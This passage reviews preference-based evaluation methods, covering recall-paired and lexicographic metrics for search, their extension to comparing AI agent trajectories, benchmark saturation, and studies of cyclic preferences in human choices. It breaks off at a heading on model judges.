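Diaz and Ferraro then removed some of the data and checked how well each method reproduced its own original ranking of the systems. With fewer queries, recall-paired preference did this at least as well as average precision and NDCG. With fewer relevance labels, it was about as stable as NDCG, while average precision deteriorated, especially when more than half of the labels were missing. Recall-paired preference is therefore practical for collections with incomplete labels. However, the test only measures consistency, so a method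 that always gave the same wrong ranking would also pass.

The largest gains were in discriminative power. The table gives it in percent, based on Tukey tests, which allow for the number of systems compared:

| Dataset | Recall-paired preference | Average precision | NDCG | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust 2004 | 63.5 | 52.9 | 54.5 | 22.8 |
| Passage ranking 2020 | 45.7 | 30.1 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
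| Web 2013 | 48.4 | 29.0 | 41.5 | 6.0 |
| Document ranking 2020 | 18.8 | 17.7 | 18.1 | 2.9 |
| Web 2014 | 48.7 | 44.1 | 49.9 | 18.9 |
| Films (MovieLens) | 94.3 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 83.8 |

On Robust, which has 5,995 pairs of systems, recall-paired preference distinguished 536 more pairs than NDCG. It came first on 15 of the 16 datasets, all but Web 2014. In a second set of tests, which used corrected t-tests, NDCG was ahead on Web 2014 and on the beer recommendations. With thousands of users, as in the recommendation data, every method distinguished most of the systems, which left little room for improvement.

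Recall-paired preference counts votes instead of subtracting scores, and unlike NDCG, it gives the later relevant documents as much weight as the first. The version with weights proportional to 1/i helps to separate these two effects, because it still counts votes but emphasizes the first few relevant documents. In the Tukey tests, it found differences in 51.1% of the Robust pairs, fewer than NDCG, and it trailed NDCG on 8 of the 16 datasets. In the t-tests, it trailed on five. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from using the later documents, which a metric could also do. The average position of the relevant documents is an obvious metric to try, but Diaz and Ferraro report no discriminative power for it.

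Evaluators can also raise the discriminative power of ordinary metrics by changing their weights. *New Metrics to Encourage Innovation and Diversity in Information Retrieval Approaches* (2023) adds a weight for rareness to average precision. On one older TREC collection, this raised the number of significantly different pairs from 541 to 701. Adding the weight to precision in the top 100 results raised the number from 61 to 237 on a 2020 collection but lowered it slightly on Web 2014. A gain in discriminative power is therefore not by itself evidence that preferences are more expressive than scores.

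### Lexicographic precision and recall

Someone looking up a fact may need only one good document. Reciprocal rank suits this purpose, but good systems often tie because each puts a relevant document first. *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation* (Diaz, 2023) proposes lexicographic precision to break these ties. The evaluator compares the positions of the first relevant document in each list, and if they are the same, compares the second, then the third, until the lists differ. A list with a higher reciprocal rank also ranks higher under lexicographic precision. Two lists tie only if all their relevant documents are at the same positions.

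To average these preferences over queries, the evaluator also needs to give each one a size. One version records only which list won. The other uses the difference in reciprocal positions where the lists first differ. If both lists have a relevant document at position 1, and their second relevant documents are at positions 3 and 7, the first version gives 1 and the second gives 1/3 − 1/7, or about 0.19.

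Diaz tested whether it makes sense to break a tie on the first relevant document by looking at later ones. He took pairs of lists whose first relevant documents were at different positions, hid those documents, and used the rest to predict which list had done better. He was right 86% of the time on Robust and 93% on passage ranking from 2020, but only 59% on the beer recommendations, where guessing would give 50%. Breaking ties this way is therefore much better justified for search than for the beer recommendations.

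In search, ties fell from 44% of comparisons to 0.4% on Robust, and from 81% to 0.2% on a 2021 document-ranking task. Discriminative power changed much less, rising on Robust from 23.6% of system pairs to about 27% with either version. This was still far below the 54.5% that NDCG achieved in the earlier experiments.

In Diaz's Tukey tests, the version that records only the winner did worse than reciprocal rank on 6 of 18 datasets, and the version that uses the size of the difference did worse on only two, although he writes that both outperform it. On Web 2010, the winner-only version reduced ties from 26% to 0.6%, but discriminative power also fell, from 18.3% to 13.5%. This is likely because it counts a small difference in the fifth relevant document as much as a large one in the first. When such differences are mostly due to chance, using them to break ties adds noise.

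Lexicographic recall applies the same idea from the bottom of the ranking, for users who need every relevant document. Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra (2023), in *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation*, point out that a document labelled relevant may still be useless to someone, for example because they have already read it. They therefore imagine one user for every possible selection of useful documents. With three relevant documents there are seven users, and the worst served is the one who needs only the lowest-ranked of the three. A metric based on that document alone produces many ties, because most systems fail to return some relevant documents, and the evaluator places all the missing documents at the bottom. Lexicographic recall breaks the ties by comparing the positions of the next-lowest relevant document, and so on up the ranking.

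For the three lists in the cycle, lexicographic precision gives the order X, Y, Z, and lexicographic recall gives Y, Z, X. Neither rule can produce a cycle on a single query. Like the ranking of agents by tasks solved and then by steps, the order under lexicographic recall can be written as a score. If the positions of the relevant documents are written as digits, from last to first, X becomes 951, Y becomes 762 and Z becomes 843, and the lowest number is best. Diaz and colleagues construct a similar metric, but warn that it can exceed a computer's numerical precision. With 100 relevant documents in a collection of a million, the digit method would need about 600 digits, so preferences are more convenient. However, if the evaluator records only which system won each query, the totals over several queries can still form a cycle.

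When systems returned more than 1,000 results, lexicographic recall detected slightly more differences than existing recall metrics in the standard tests, and clearly more in the Tukey tests. With 100 results or fewer, it had no advantage. Diaz and colleagues recommend long lists for any evaluation of recall.

*Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) uses the same rule to compare systems by their worst queries. Each system first receives an ordinary score, such as average precision, on every query. The evaluator compares the two systems' lowest scores, and moves up to the next-lowest if they tie. On Robust, 54 of the 110 systems tied when only the worst query counted, and 2 tied under the full rule. But the result depends on the first pair of scores that differ, so a tiny difference on a single query may decide it. Diaz acknowledges that the rule, unlike an average, is not statistical by definition.

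### Are the additional differences correct?

Diaz and Ferraro acknowledge that discriminative power is "not alone sufficient to demonstrate effectiveness". They argue that recall-paired preference also correlates well with existing metrics, so it may be a more sensitive way to measure the same thing. The correlations make it unlikely that the method measures something unrelated to search quality, but they offer less support for the additional differences it finds. These differences are between systems that the older metrics could not separate, so agreement on other pairs does not show that the method ranks these pairs correctly. On single queries, the methods disagreed mostly when the scores were close.

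Chance is probably not the main explanation, because Diaz and Ferraro correct for the number of tests. *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) does not, and calls its figures a "best case" measure. However, a significant result under recall-paired preference means only that one system wins more votes on average. A system could win most votes by a position or two and lose the rest by hundreds, as list W does against V. The result would be statistically sound, but whether that system is better would depend on how much the long searches matter.

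An evaluator who knew the correct verdicts could check a method's verdicts against them. *Measuring Hypothesis Testing Errors in the Evaluation of Retrieval Systems* (2025) recommends this kind of check for comparing sets of relevance labels, because false positives and missed differences can cancel out in a simple count. Suppose that 100 pairs of systems truly differ, and a cheaper set of labels also yields 100 significant differences, only 80 of which are real. The discriminative power is unchanged, although the cheaper labels produce 20 false differences and miss 20 true ones. The studies of recall-paired preference and the two lexicographic methods report no comparison with a known true order of systems. Diaz later ran that test when he extended the approach to agents.

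The true order is harder to determine for search. Diaz and colleagues argue that user studies and behaviour records cannot validate lexicographic recall, because it deliberately emphasizes needs that are rare among actual users. They instead defend it on ethical grounds, using John Rawls's principle that an arrangement should be judged by how it treats the worst off. An evaluator who rejects that principle has no reason to accept the additional preferences that lexicographic recall produces, however many there are.

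The case for recall-paired preference depends more on facts about users. Z beats X only if more than half of users want two or three documents. If 60% want just one, X is the better list and equal weights give the wrong answer. Diaz and Ferraro suggest learning the weights from clicks or from people's preferences between lists, which would replace the assumption of equal groups with evidence about users.

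## Comparing the trajectories of AI agents

An agent makes progress at certain steps of a task, much as a reader working down a list of search results finds relevant documents at certain positions. Diaz uses this similarity to extend recall-paired preference and lexicographic recall from search to agents. With these methods, an evaluator can often distinguish two runs even when both succeed or both fail.

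Evaluators compare trajectories partly because running one system on a modern benchmark can cost several thousand dollars, so they want to learn as much as they can from each task. Yet all-or-nothing metrics are becoming more common. Diaz searched conference abstracts for terms such as "success rate", "accuracy" and "pass@1", and found that the share using such a term in the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track rose from 5% in 2022 to 18% in 2025. Some of those papers may also report finer measures that their abstracts don't mention.

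Successful runs can differ in ways a user would notice. *RideWay* (2026) tested 24 models on 58 tasks in which an agent uses software tools on a user's behalf. Some successful agents made many unnecessary tool calls, and others asked many unnecessary questions. In one run, the agent asked for the same address three times, even though the user had twice told it to "handle it".

### Time-to-return

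In reinforcement learning, an agent's return is the total reward it has collected. Diaz scales it so that 0 means no progress and 1 means success, and considers only tasks on which an agent can't lose progress. The time-to-return, T(R), is the first step at which the agent's return is at least R, or infinity if the return never reaches R.

Diaz compares his measures with success rate and two other scalar metrics. Partial return measures progress as the highest return the agent reached, regardless of time. The path-length metric is 1/T(1) for a successful run and 0 for an unsuccessful one, so it accounts for time but ignores partial progress.

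The path-length metric is a simplified version of Success weighted by Path Length, which *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommends for agents navigating to a goal. For a successful run, the original metric divides the length of the shortest possible path by the length of the agent's path. Diaz leaves out the shortest path, so an evaluator needs only the log of the run.

This change can't affect which agent wins on a single task, but it does affect how much each task counts in the average. Suppose an agent takes twice as many steps as necessary. Under the original metric, it loses 0.5 whether the shortest path has 5 steps or 50. Under the simplified version, it loses 0.1 on the 5-step task and 0.01 on the 50-step task. Short tasks therefore dominate the average, so the path-length metric may do worse in the comparison than the original would have.

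### Three ways to compare two runs

Suppose that agents J and L both complete a task with three equally valuable milestones:

| Progress | J's step | L's step | Steps J needed since the last milestone | Steps L needed since the last milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2/3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 4 |

The agents tie on success rate and on partial return. The path-length metric favours J by 1/11 − 1/12, or about 0.008.

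Lexicographic return starts with the completed task. If only one agent completed it, that agent wins, and if both did, the quicker one wins. If neither did, or if they finished at the same step, the evaluator moves down to the next level of progress, and continues until the times differ:

Δ(J, L) = sgn(T_L(R\*) − T_J(R\*))

Here R\* is the highest level that the two agents reached at different times. J finished one step before L, so the result is 1, a full win for J.

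Return-paired preference compares the agents at every level and weights each comparison by the amount of progress involved:

Δ(J, L) = Σ (R_k − R_{k−1}) × sgn(T_L(R_k) − T_J(R_k))

The levels are 0, 1 and every return between them that either agent reached. If neither agent reached a level, they tie on it. J reached all three milestones first, so the result is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1.

Interval-paired preference compares how long each agent took to get from one level to the next. If d(k) = T(R_k) − T(R_{k−1}), then

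Δ(J, L) = Σ (R_k − R_{k−1}) × sgn(d_L(k) − d_J(k))

J was quicker to the first milestone, but L was quicker over each of the next two stretches. The result is 1/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = −1/3, so L wins by one third even though J reached every milestone first. Diaz describes the measure as closer to consistency of progress than to overall speed. It could help a developer find out which agent handles the later stages of a task better, but it is a poor guide to choosing one for the whole task.

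Interval-paired preference also needs a rule for intervals that an agent never begins. Diaz sets ∞ − ∞ to 0 when comparing arrival times, which makes two failures a tie. If an evaluator applied the same convention to the time between two levels, an agent that reached neither would be given a time of 0, as if it had covered the interval instantly.

Return-paired preference can favour an agent that fails. Suppose agent M reaches the first two milestones at steps 4 and 7 and then gets stuck. It beats L at two of the three levels and wins by one third, even though L completed the task. This may be acceptable when partial results are valuable, as in gathering information, which Diaz gives as a natural use. It makes less sense for a bug fix that either works or doesn't. Lexicographic return always ranks a completed task above an uncompleted one.

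The measures also differ in whether a score could replace them. The three agents in the milestone example that opened the discussion of cycles form the same cycle under return-paired preference, because it is the same rule when all milestones have equal weight. Under interval-paired preference, A beats B but C ties with both, which no score can represent either. Lexicographic return ranks the agents by when they finished: C, A, B. It can be written as a score on a single task, as can lexicographic recall, the counterpart that Diaz and colleagues proposed for search.

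### When speed outweighs success

Diaz describes lexicographic return as the most conservative of the three, because it keeps every verdict of success rate on a single task and only breaks ties. The same is not true of the average over many tasks. The five-task case in which Diaz warns against averaging success and time separately shows why. In the table, positive numbers favour A and negative numbers favour B:

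| Task | A's steps | B's steps | Success rate | Path-length metric | Lexicographic return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.500 | −1 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 0 | −0.009 | −1 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 0 | −0.009 | −1 |
| 4 | 11 | 10 | 0 | −0.009 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | failed | 1 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Mean | 7.2 | 7.75 (solved tasks only) | 0.2 | 0.095 | −0.6 |

B wins clearly on average under lexicographic return, even though it failed task 5. The other two preferences give the same result because all three are identical when the logs record only success and the number of steps.

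A scores higher than B on the path-length metric, which uses the same information. A also scores higher on the original metric, which includes the shortest path, by 0.85 to 0.80 if the quicker run on each task is the shortest possible.

Diaz's measures need no exchange rate between time and value within a task. But an evaluator who averages the results over tasks introduces one, by treating a one-step lead on one task as equal in value to a success on another. This rate is rather extreme, since a user would rarely accept a failure in return for saving two steps elsewhere.

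### Results on five families of benchmarks

Diaz tested the measures on five families of benchmarks:

| Family | Tasks | Systems | What the logs contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBoard | Six sets, including household, science and shopping tasks | 12 | Progress during each run |
| OpenHands Index | Four sets, mostly software engineering | 18–22 | Success and number of steps |
| TheAgentCompany | 175 workplace tasks | 16 | Final partial score and number of steps |
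| TALES | Two sets of text adventures | 53–54 | Progress during each run |
| Gridworlds | Three small simulated worlds | 18–30 | Progress during each run |

The gridworld agents range from one that acts at random to a planner that always takes the shortest route. Most of the agents in between learned by trial and error.

To find significant differences, Diaz used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the tasks and recomputes the result. He corrected for the number of system pairs in two ways. The strict correction limits the chance of even one false positive. The lenient one limits the expected share of false positives among the differences found. The table averages the results over the five families, with every column but the last in percent:

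| Measure | Ties | Discriminative power (lenient) | Discriminative power (strict) | Agreement between half-samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 74.9 | 58.5 | 45.0 | 0.73 |
| Partial return | 49.7 | 73.4 | 56.5 | 0.82 |
| Path-length metric | 63.4 | 60.2 | 39.0 | 0.70 |
| Lexicographic return | 33.9 | 77.8 | 66.2 | 0.85 |
| Return-paired preference | 34.8 | 78.4 | 61.5 | 0.85 |
| Interval-paired preference | 35.1 | 73.8 | 53.3 | 0.81 |

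For the last column, Diaz randomly split the tasks into two halves, ranked the systems on each half, and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ. Lexicographic return and return-paired preference were the most consistent, although partial return came close.

The preferences tied less than half as often as success rate, and return-paired preference found significant differences between 78.4% of system pairs, compared with 58.5% for success rate. Diaz attributes the additional power partly to finer values, since return-paired preference distinguishes a narrow win from a complete one. But lexicographic return, which records only wins, losses and ties, did about as well under the lenient correction and better under the strict one, so having fewer ties seems to matter more than having finer values.

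Interval-paired preference was less dependable. On the text adventures, it distinguished only 5.5% of system pairs under the strict correction, compared with 68.0% for lexicographic return. In 9.3% of those pairs, removing a single task could reverse which system was ahead.

On average across all families, removing a single task could reverse 5.5% of pairs under the path-length metric and 1.9% under return-paired preference. Success rate and lexicographic return had no reversals because both give each task a result of 1, 0 or −1, so removing one task can reduce a lead of one to a tie but can't reverse it.

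Diaz also checked for false positives. For each text adventure, he took two runs of the same model and treated them as runs of different models. None of the measures showed a significant difference after either correction, so the preferences were not turning random variation between runs into apparent differences between systems. The check cannot show whether a real difference between two systems reflects quality. If one system tends to take more steps than another for harmless reasons, it does so in both of its runs, and comparing those runs does not reveal the problem.

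### Agents with a known order

For agents, unlike search systems, Diaz tested the verdicts against a known order. In each of the three gridworlds, he made 19 versions of the planner that replaced some of its actions with random ones. The more often an agent acts at random, the worse it should perform. With the planner itself, there are 20 agents in each world, which form 190 pairs, or 570 across all three.

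Success rate ordered only 12.8% of the pairs correctly, compared with 91.8% for the path-length metric and between 94.2% and 95.8% for the three preferences. Success rate scored below the 50% expected from guessing because ties count as errors. When Diaz randomly deleted some of the recorded rewards, the accuracy of success rate rose towards 50% because the deletions broke ties at random. The preferences became less accurate but remained more accurate than the scalar metrics.

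Differences between the path-length metric and the preferences were larger when Diaz also required the result to be statistically significant. This table gives the percentage of pairs that each measure ordered both correctly and significantly, under the lenient correction:

| Measure | Taxi | DoorKey | FourRooms | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path-length metric | 1.6 | 77.9 | 64.7 | 48.1 |
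| Lexicographic return | 34.7 | 75.3 | 74.7 | 61.6 |
| Return-paired preference | 38.4 | 76.3 | 74.7 | 63.2 |
| Interval-paired preference | 34.7 | 77.9 | 74.7 | 62.5 |

Return-paired preference found 86 more pairs than the path-length metric, and 70 of them came from Taxi, where the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. In DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, the path-length metric did slightly better.

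The Taxi agents were very similar. Even the worst replaced only about one action in 175 with a random one. If a task takes about ten steps, that agent takes a random action in roughly 6 of the 100 tasks, so the evidence that it is worse comes from a handful of delays. A preference counts each delay as one loss, but the path-length metric gives a delay more weight on a short task than on a long one. This adds variation to a small sample, which may explain why the metric showed so few differences.

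On FourRooms, return-paired preference found more of the true differences with 50% to 60% of the tasks than the path-length metric did with all of them. An evaluator looking for small differences in speed could therefore use considerably less computation.

But the agents in this test differ mainly in how many steps they waste. In Taxi and DoorKey, success rate and partial return ordered no pair correctly, because the agents tied on what they accomplished. The known order in effect ranks the agents by speed, so the test shows that measures of speed can recover that ranking. It doesn't show which measure would best identify the more capable of two agents that make different kinds of mistakes, or that trade speed for reliability. Diaz acknowledges that the findings need checking on real agents, whose true order is unknown.

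### Comparing runs or using more information

The preferences use more information than success rate and compare two runs directly. Testing them against scalar metrics that use the same information can show how much the direct comparison contributes.

Partial return, an ordinary score that doesn't use time, provides much of the benefit. Compared with success rate, it raises discriminative power from 58.5% to 73.4%, three quarters of the gain that return-paired preference achieves. Lexicographic return reduces ties by 41 percentage points, and partial return accounts for 25 of them.

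The OpenHands data provide a cleaner test because they contain only success and the number of steps. Under both the path-length metric and the preferences, two runs tie exactly when both fail or both succeed in the same number of steps. The two methods differ only in how much each win counts. Under the lenient correction, the path-length metric distinguished 77.1% of system pairs and the preferences distinguished 78.0%. Under the strict correction, the figures were 59.7% and 63.7%. Direct comparison helped a little, but a scalar metric captured most of the information.

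Elsewhere the path-length metric did much worse, mainly because it scores every unfinished run as 0. On the text adventures, it distinguished 25.9% of pairs under the lenient correction, compared with 80.4% for return-paired preference. The text adventures alone account for about 60% of the average gap between the two measures.

In an appendix, Diaz tested two scalar metrics that use both progress and time. One is the area under the curve of progress over the course of a run, which is larger when the agent makes progress early. The other is discounted return, which gives less credit for progress the later it comes. The table compares them with the preferences. Diaz reran the analysis, so the figures in the last column differ slightly from those above. All columns are in percent:

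| Measure | Ties | Discriminative power (lenient) | Discriminative power (strict) | Known orderings found, with significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 34.1 | 76.3 | 59.5 | 47.2 |
| Discounted return | 33.9 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 47.2 |
| Lexicographic return | 33.9 | 77.8 | 66.2 | 61.4 |
| Return-paired preference | 34.8 | 78.4 | 61.5 | 63.7 |
| Interval-paired preference | 35.1 | 73.8 | 53.3 | 62.5 |

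Discounted return tied as rarely as lexicographic return and had the highest discriminative power of any measure under both corrections. The two metrics were nearly as consistent between half-samples as the best preferences, at 0.83 and 0.84 compared with 0.85. Fewer ties and greater discriminative power therefore come from using more information, and an evaluator can get both while still using scores.

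On the agents with a known order, the preferences still detected more of the differences (61% to 64%) than the richer metrics did (47%). Both kinds of measure ordered about 94% to 96% of the pairs correctly, so the preferences' advantage is in statistical certainty. It probably comes from counting wins instead of adding up their sizes, which works well when one agent is slightly but consistently quicker. Counting wins also produces the questionable verdict in the five-task case, where one agent is usually a little quicker but occasionally fails.

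Preferences are also simpler to set up, because they require no discount rate or other parameter. Still, benchmark designers can build progress and time into a score if they make such choices. *DataClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on financial data analysis, reports the fraction of milestones an agent reached and whether it reached them in good time. For correct answers, it also divides the number of steps in a reference solution by the number the agent took.

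### Whether faster is better

All three preferences are based on the assumption that if two agents make the same progress, the one that made it sooner is better. In Diaz's data, success alone decides about 25% of the comparisons. Lexicographic return decides another 41% based on speed or partial progress, and the remaining 34% are ties. A rule that uses speed only to break ties can therefore depend on the tie-breaker more often than on success.

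Speed is a reasonable tie-breaker when every step costs money or keeps a user waiting. It is less suitable when extra steps make a result more reliable in ways the benchmark doesn't check. An agent that tests its code before submitting will lose to one that submits the same code untested. Diaz concedes that a preference for speed may be undesirable in some domains.

*DeployBench* (2026), which tests agents on installing and running research software, found that run length was a poor guide to success. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged the most steps, about 58 each, but did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex, which averaged 44.5. In unsuccessful runs, agents spent more of their time retrying installations and less of it inspecting the environment than in successful runs. A step count does not distinguish wasted effort from careful preparation.

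Step counts also depend on how a step is defined. In the same benchmark, Grok-4.20 issued an average of 10.4 commands per task, but it chained so many operations together that these commands contained 115.3 separate parts. It would look much quicker to an evaluator who counted commands than to one who counted the parts. Comparing runs directly doesn't solve this, because the evaluator still has to decide what to count. A developer could even improve an agent's measured results by teaching it to pack more work into each command.

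*RideWay* counts only the tool calls and questions that exceed a human reference. This avoids penalising an agent for steps that the task requires, but someone has to establish the reference for every task. Diaz's measures need no reference, which makes them easier to apply to existing logs, but they don't separate necessary steps from redundant ones.

Progress labels are another source of error. Diaz warns that if the intermediate goals are noisy, poorly calibrated or too numerous, his measures may magnify flaws in the labels. In *DataClawBench*, for example, a language model judges whether an agent has reached a milestone. A wrong judgment would affect any measure that uses milestones, whether it compares runs or scores them. Lexicographic return limits the effect of such errors on tasks where at least one agent succeeds, since the time of completion usually decides the comparison, whereas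 return-paired preference counts every milestone.

### Saturated benchmarks

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best systems. Diaz suggests that the measure may be partly responsible, along with the easy questions or old data that researchers often blame. In his data, success rate distinguished systems best on tasks of medium difficulty and poorly when nearly all systems failed or nearly all succeeded. Partial return distinguished systems when most failed but not when most succeeded. Return-paired preference distinguished them across the whole range of difficulty. Diaz made a similar argument about reciprocal rank in 2023.

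*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. The paper calls a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models and their performance is close to the ceiling. If the best models are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling, it calls the benchmark stagnated.

Their saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in their scores:

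saturation = e^(−r²), where r = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the uncertainty as if each benchmark had only the square root of its number of questions, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating.

This adjustment has a large effect. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, and the first and fifth models score 92% and 88%. The index is 0.84 (high saturation) with an adjusted size of 20 questions, but 0.03 (low saturation) with all 400. Akhtar and colleagues report that when they use the full size, only 18% of benchmarks stay in the same category out of five, although their ranking changes little. The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on how they measure uncertainty.

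In Akhtar and colleagues' analysis, a benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors of saturation, while keeping the test data private made no clear difference. The result for size fits Diaz's argument, because an evaluator can reduce uncertainty by adding questions or by learning more from each one. Akhtar and colleagues also warn that a single accuracy score can hide differences between models. But many of the benchmarks they studied consist of questions with one answer each, with no sequence of steps to compare, so Diaz's solution applies mainly to agents.

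His evidence also concerns a somewhat different problem, because discriminative power counts all pairs of systems, including strong ones against weak ones. Among 22 systems there are 231 pairs, and only 10 of those pair two of the top five. A measure could distinguish the systems in most of the 231 pairs and still fail to separate the top five. The gridworld agents with a known order all perform close to the best possible level, so they test whether a measure can separate the best agents, but only in simple worlds and only for differences in speed.

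Whether a finer measure can make a benchmark useful again depends on why the systems tie. When most of them fail, partial progress can show which came closest, which is still a measure of their ability to do the task. When nearly all succeed, the remaining differences are in how quickly they do it. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news if the benchmark is valid and the models have mastered the task. An evaluator can then rank the systems again by switching to lexicographic return, but this compares their efficiency and doesn't change the finding that they can do the task.

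Comparing trajectories also cannot correct a faulty definition of success. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, have tests that reject working solutions. An agent whose correct solution fails such a test loses to any agent that passes it, however the evaluator compares their runs.

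## Cycles in the judgments of people and language models

Cycles are easy to construct on paper. For decades before anyone used a language model as a judge, psychologists and economists had studied whether real judges produce them.

### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky describes a sensible rule that leads to cycles. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so the employer ignores IQ differences of up to 3 points and in those cases picks the more experienced applicant. Suppose that applicants X, Y and Z have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and 6, 4 and 2 years of experience. The employer prefers X to Y and Y to Z for their experience, but prefers Z to X because Z's IQ is 6 points higher.

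To find out whether people choose this way, Tversky used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards gave the payoff as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and take the higher payoff. When choosing between A and E, he expected them to notice the larger difference and take the better odds.

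Eighteen Harvard students attended a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. The majority choices of six students violated transitivity, always in the predicted direction. One student chose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80% and D over E 85%, but also chose E over A 85% of the time. Another student explained that he took the higher payoff when two gambles were similar and the better odds when they were far apart. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

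Selecting the students was reasonable because Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce cycles reliably, not how common they are. He gave 36 other students a single session without selecting them first. Thirteen met the criterion he had used to choose the original eight, while about six would have met it by flipping coins. When he doubled the differences in odds, only six did. The pattern seems to depend on differences small enough for people to ignore.

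### Cyclic or changing preferences

Someone who has a consistent ranking at every moment can still produce a cycle if the ranking changes between choices. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a student who regularly offers his adviser two of three meeting places. She always picks the one closer to where she is teaching that day. She teaches in three buildings equally often. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C from the first building, B, C, A from the second, and C, A, B from the third. She therefore chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. No fixed score for the three places can reproduce these choices.

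Regenwetter and his coauthors test whether changing rankings could explain a set of choices. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the probabilities of these three choices can add up to at most 2, however often the ranking changes. The adviser's probabilities add up to exactly 2, which is within the limit. Another adviser who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and C over A 30% has a total of 2.1, which exceeds the limit even though her majority choices contain no cycle.

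Six of Tversky's eight students exceeded limits of this kind, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount. The student who chose E over A 85% of the time, for example, exceeded the limit only slightly. A single ranking can agree with at most four of the five preferences in that loop, so a student whose ranking changed between choices would agree with the loop in at most 80 of 100 choices on average. This student did so in 82, which is well within sampling error (p = 0.34 for the full test). Regenwetter and colleagues point out that Tversky's significance test used the wrong distribution. He reported significant violations for five students, but a corrected analysis from 1985 found only one.

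Similarly, of 107 other datasets that pooled choices across people, four violated the limits significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested 18 students, whom they had not selected in advance, on an updated version of Tversky's gambles and two other sets of gambles. Only 2 of the 54 sets of choices violated the limits significantly, both from the same person. Chance alone would produce two or three at the 5% level. The test was reasonably sensitive, rejecting about 77% of simulated datasets that broke the limits.

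Changing rankings could explain most of the data, but these results don't show that people's rankings actually changed. To come close to fitting the student with 82 choices, the ranking would have to rotate among orders such as A, B, C, D, E and B, C, D, E, A, each breaking the loop in a different place. Tversky's rule explains the same choices, and one student said he had used it.

Later experiments offer stronger evidence that some individual preferences are cyclic. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times and choice frequencies to separate preferences from noise. They concluded that a substantial share of the transitivity violations in two datasets could not be explained by any model with transitive preferences and noisy choices.

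Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries based on a mathematical paradox. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely payoffs: $2, $4 or $9 for L, $1, $6 or $8 for M, and $3, $5 or $7 for N. All three pay $5 on average. But L has a 5/9 chance of paying more than M, M has a 5/9 chance of paying more than N, and N has a 5/9 chance of paying more than L. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will choose in a cycle, without making any mistake. Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles can be the most common pattern in choices between such lotteries. Because they designed the lotteries to produce cycles, however, we cannot infer from this result how often cycles occur in ordinary judgments.

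### Majorities of voters and majorities of criteria

A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) works through the standard example for three judges. In the table, 1 means that the judge agrees with the preference and −1 means that the judge has the opposite one:

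| Judge | Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | B, C, A | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | C, A, B | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Mean | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Every majority is 2 to 1, and together the majorities form a cycle. If three judges each chose one of the six possible rankings at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, would produce a cycle.

One person who weighs several criteria can have cyclic preferences, as a group of voters can. In an experiment he reported in 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, X, Y, and Z, two at a time. From best to worst, the partners ranked X, Y, Z in intelligence; Y, Z, X in beauty; and Z, X, Y in wealth. Seventeen students chose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each time picking the partner who was better on two of the three criteria.

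Some critics attributed the cycles to the students not being able to say that they were indifferent. But if students had chosen at random when they had no preference, they should have produced cycles in both directions. All 17 cycles went in the direction we would expect if students chose whichever option was better on most of the criteria.

In an experiment by May (1954), 45 of 62 students chose consistently among options designed to produce a cycle. The experiment alone does not support the strong conclusion May drew in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, that in many economic situations utility theory cannot represent people's preferences even approximately.

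### Measuring cycles in model judges

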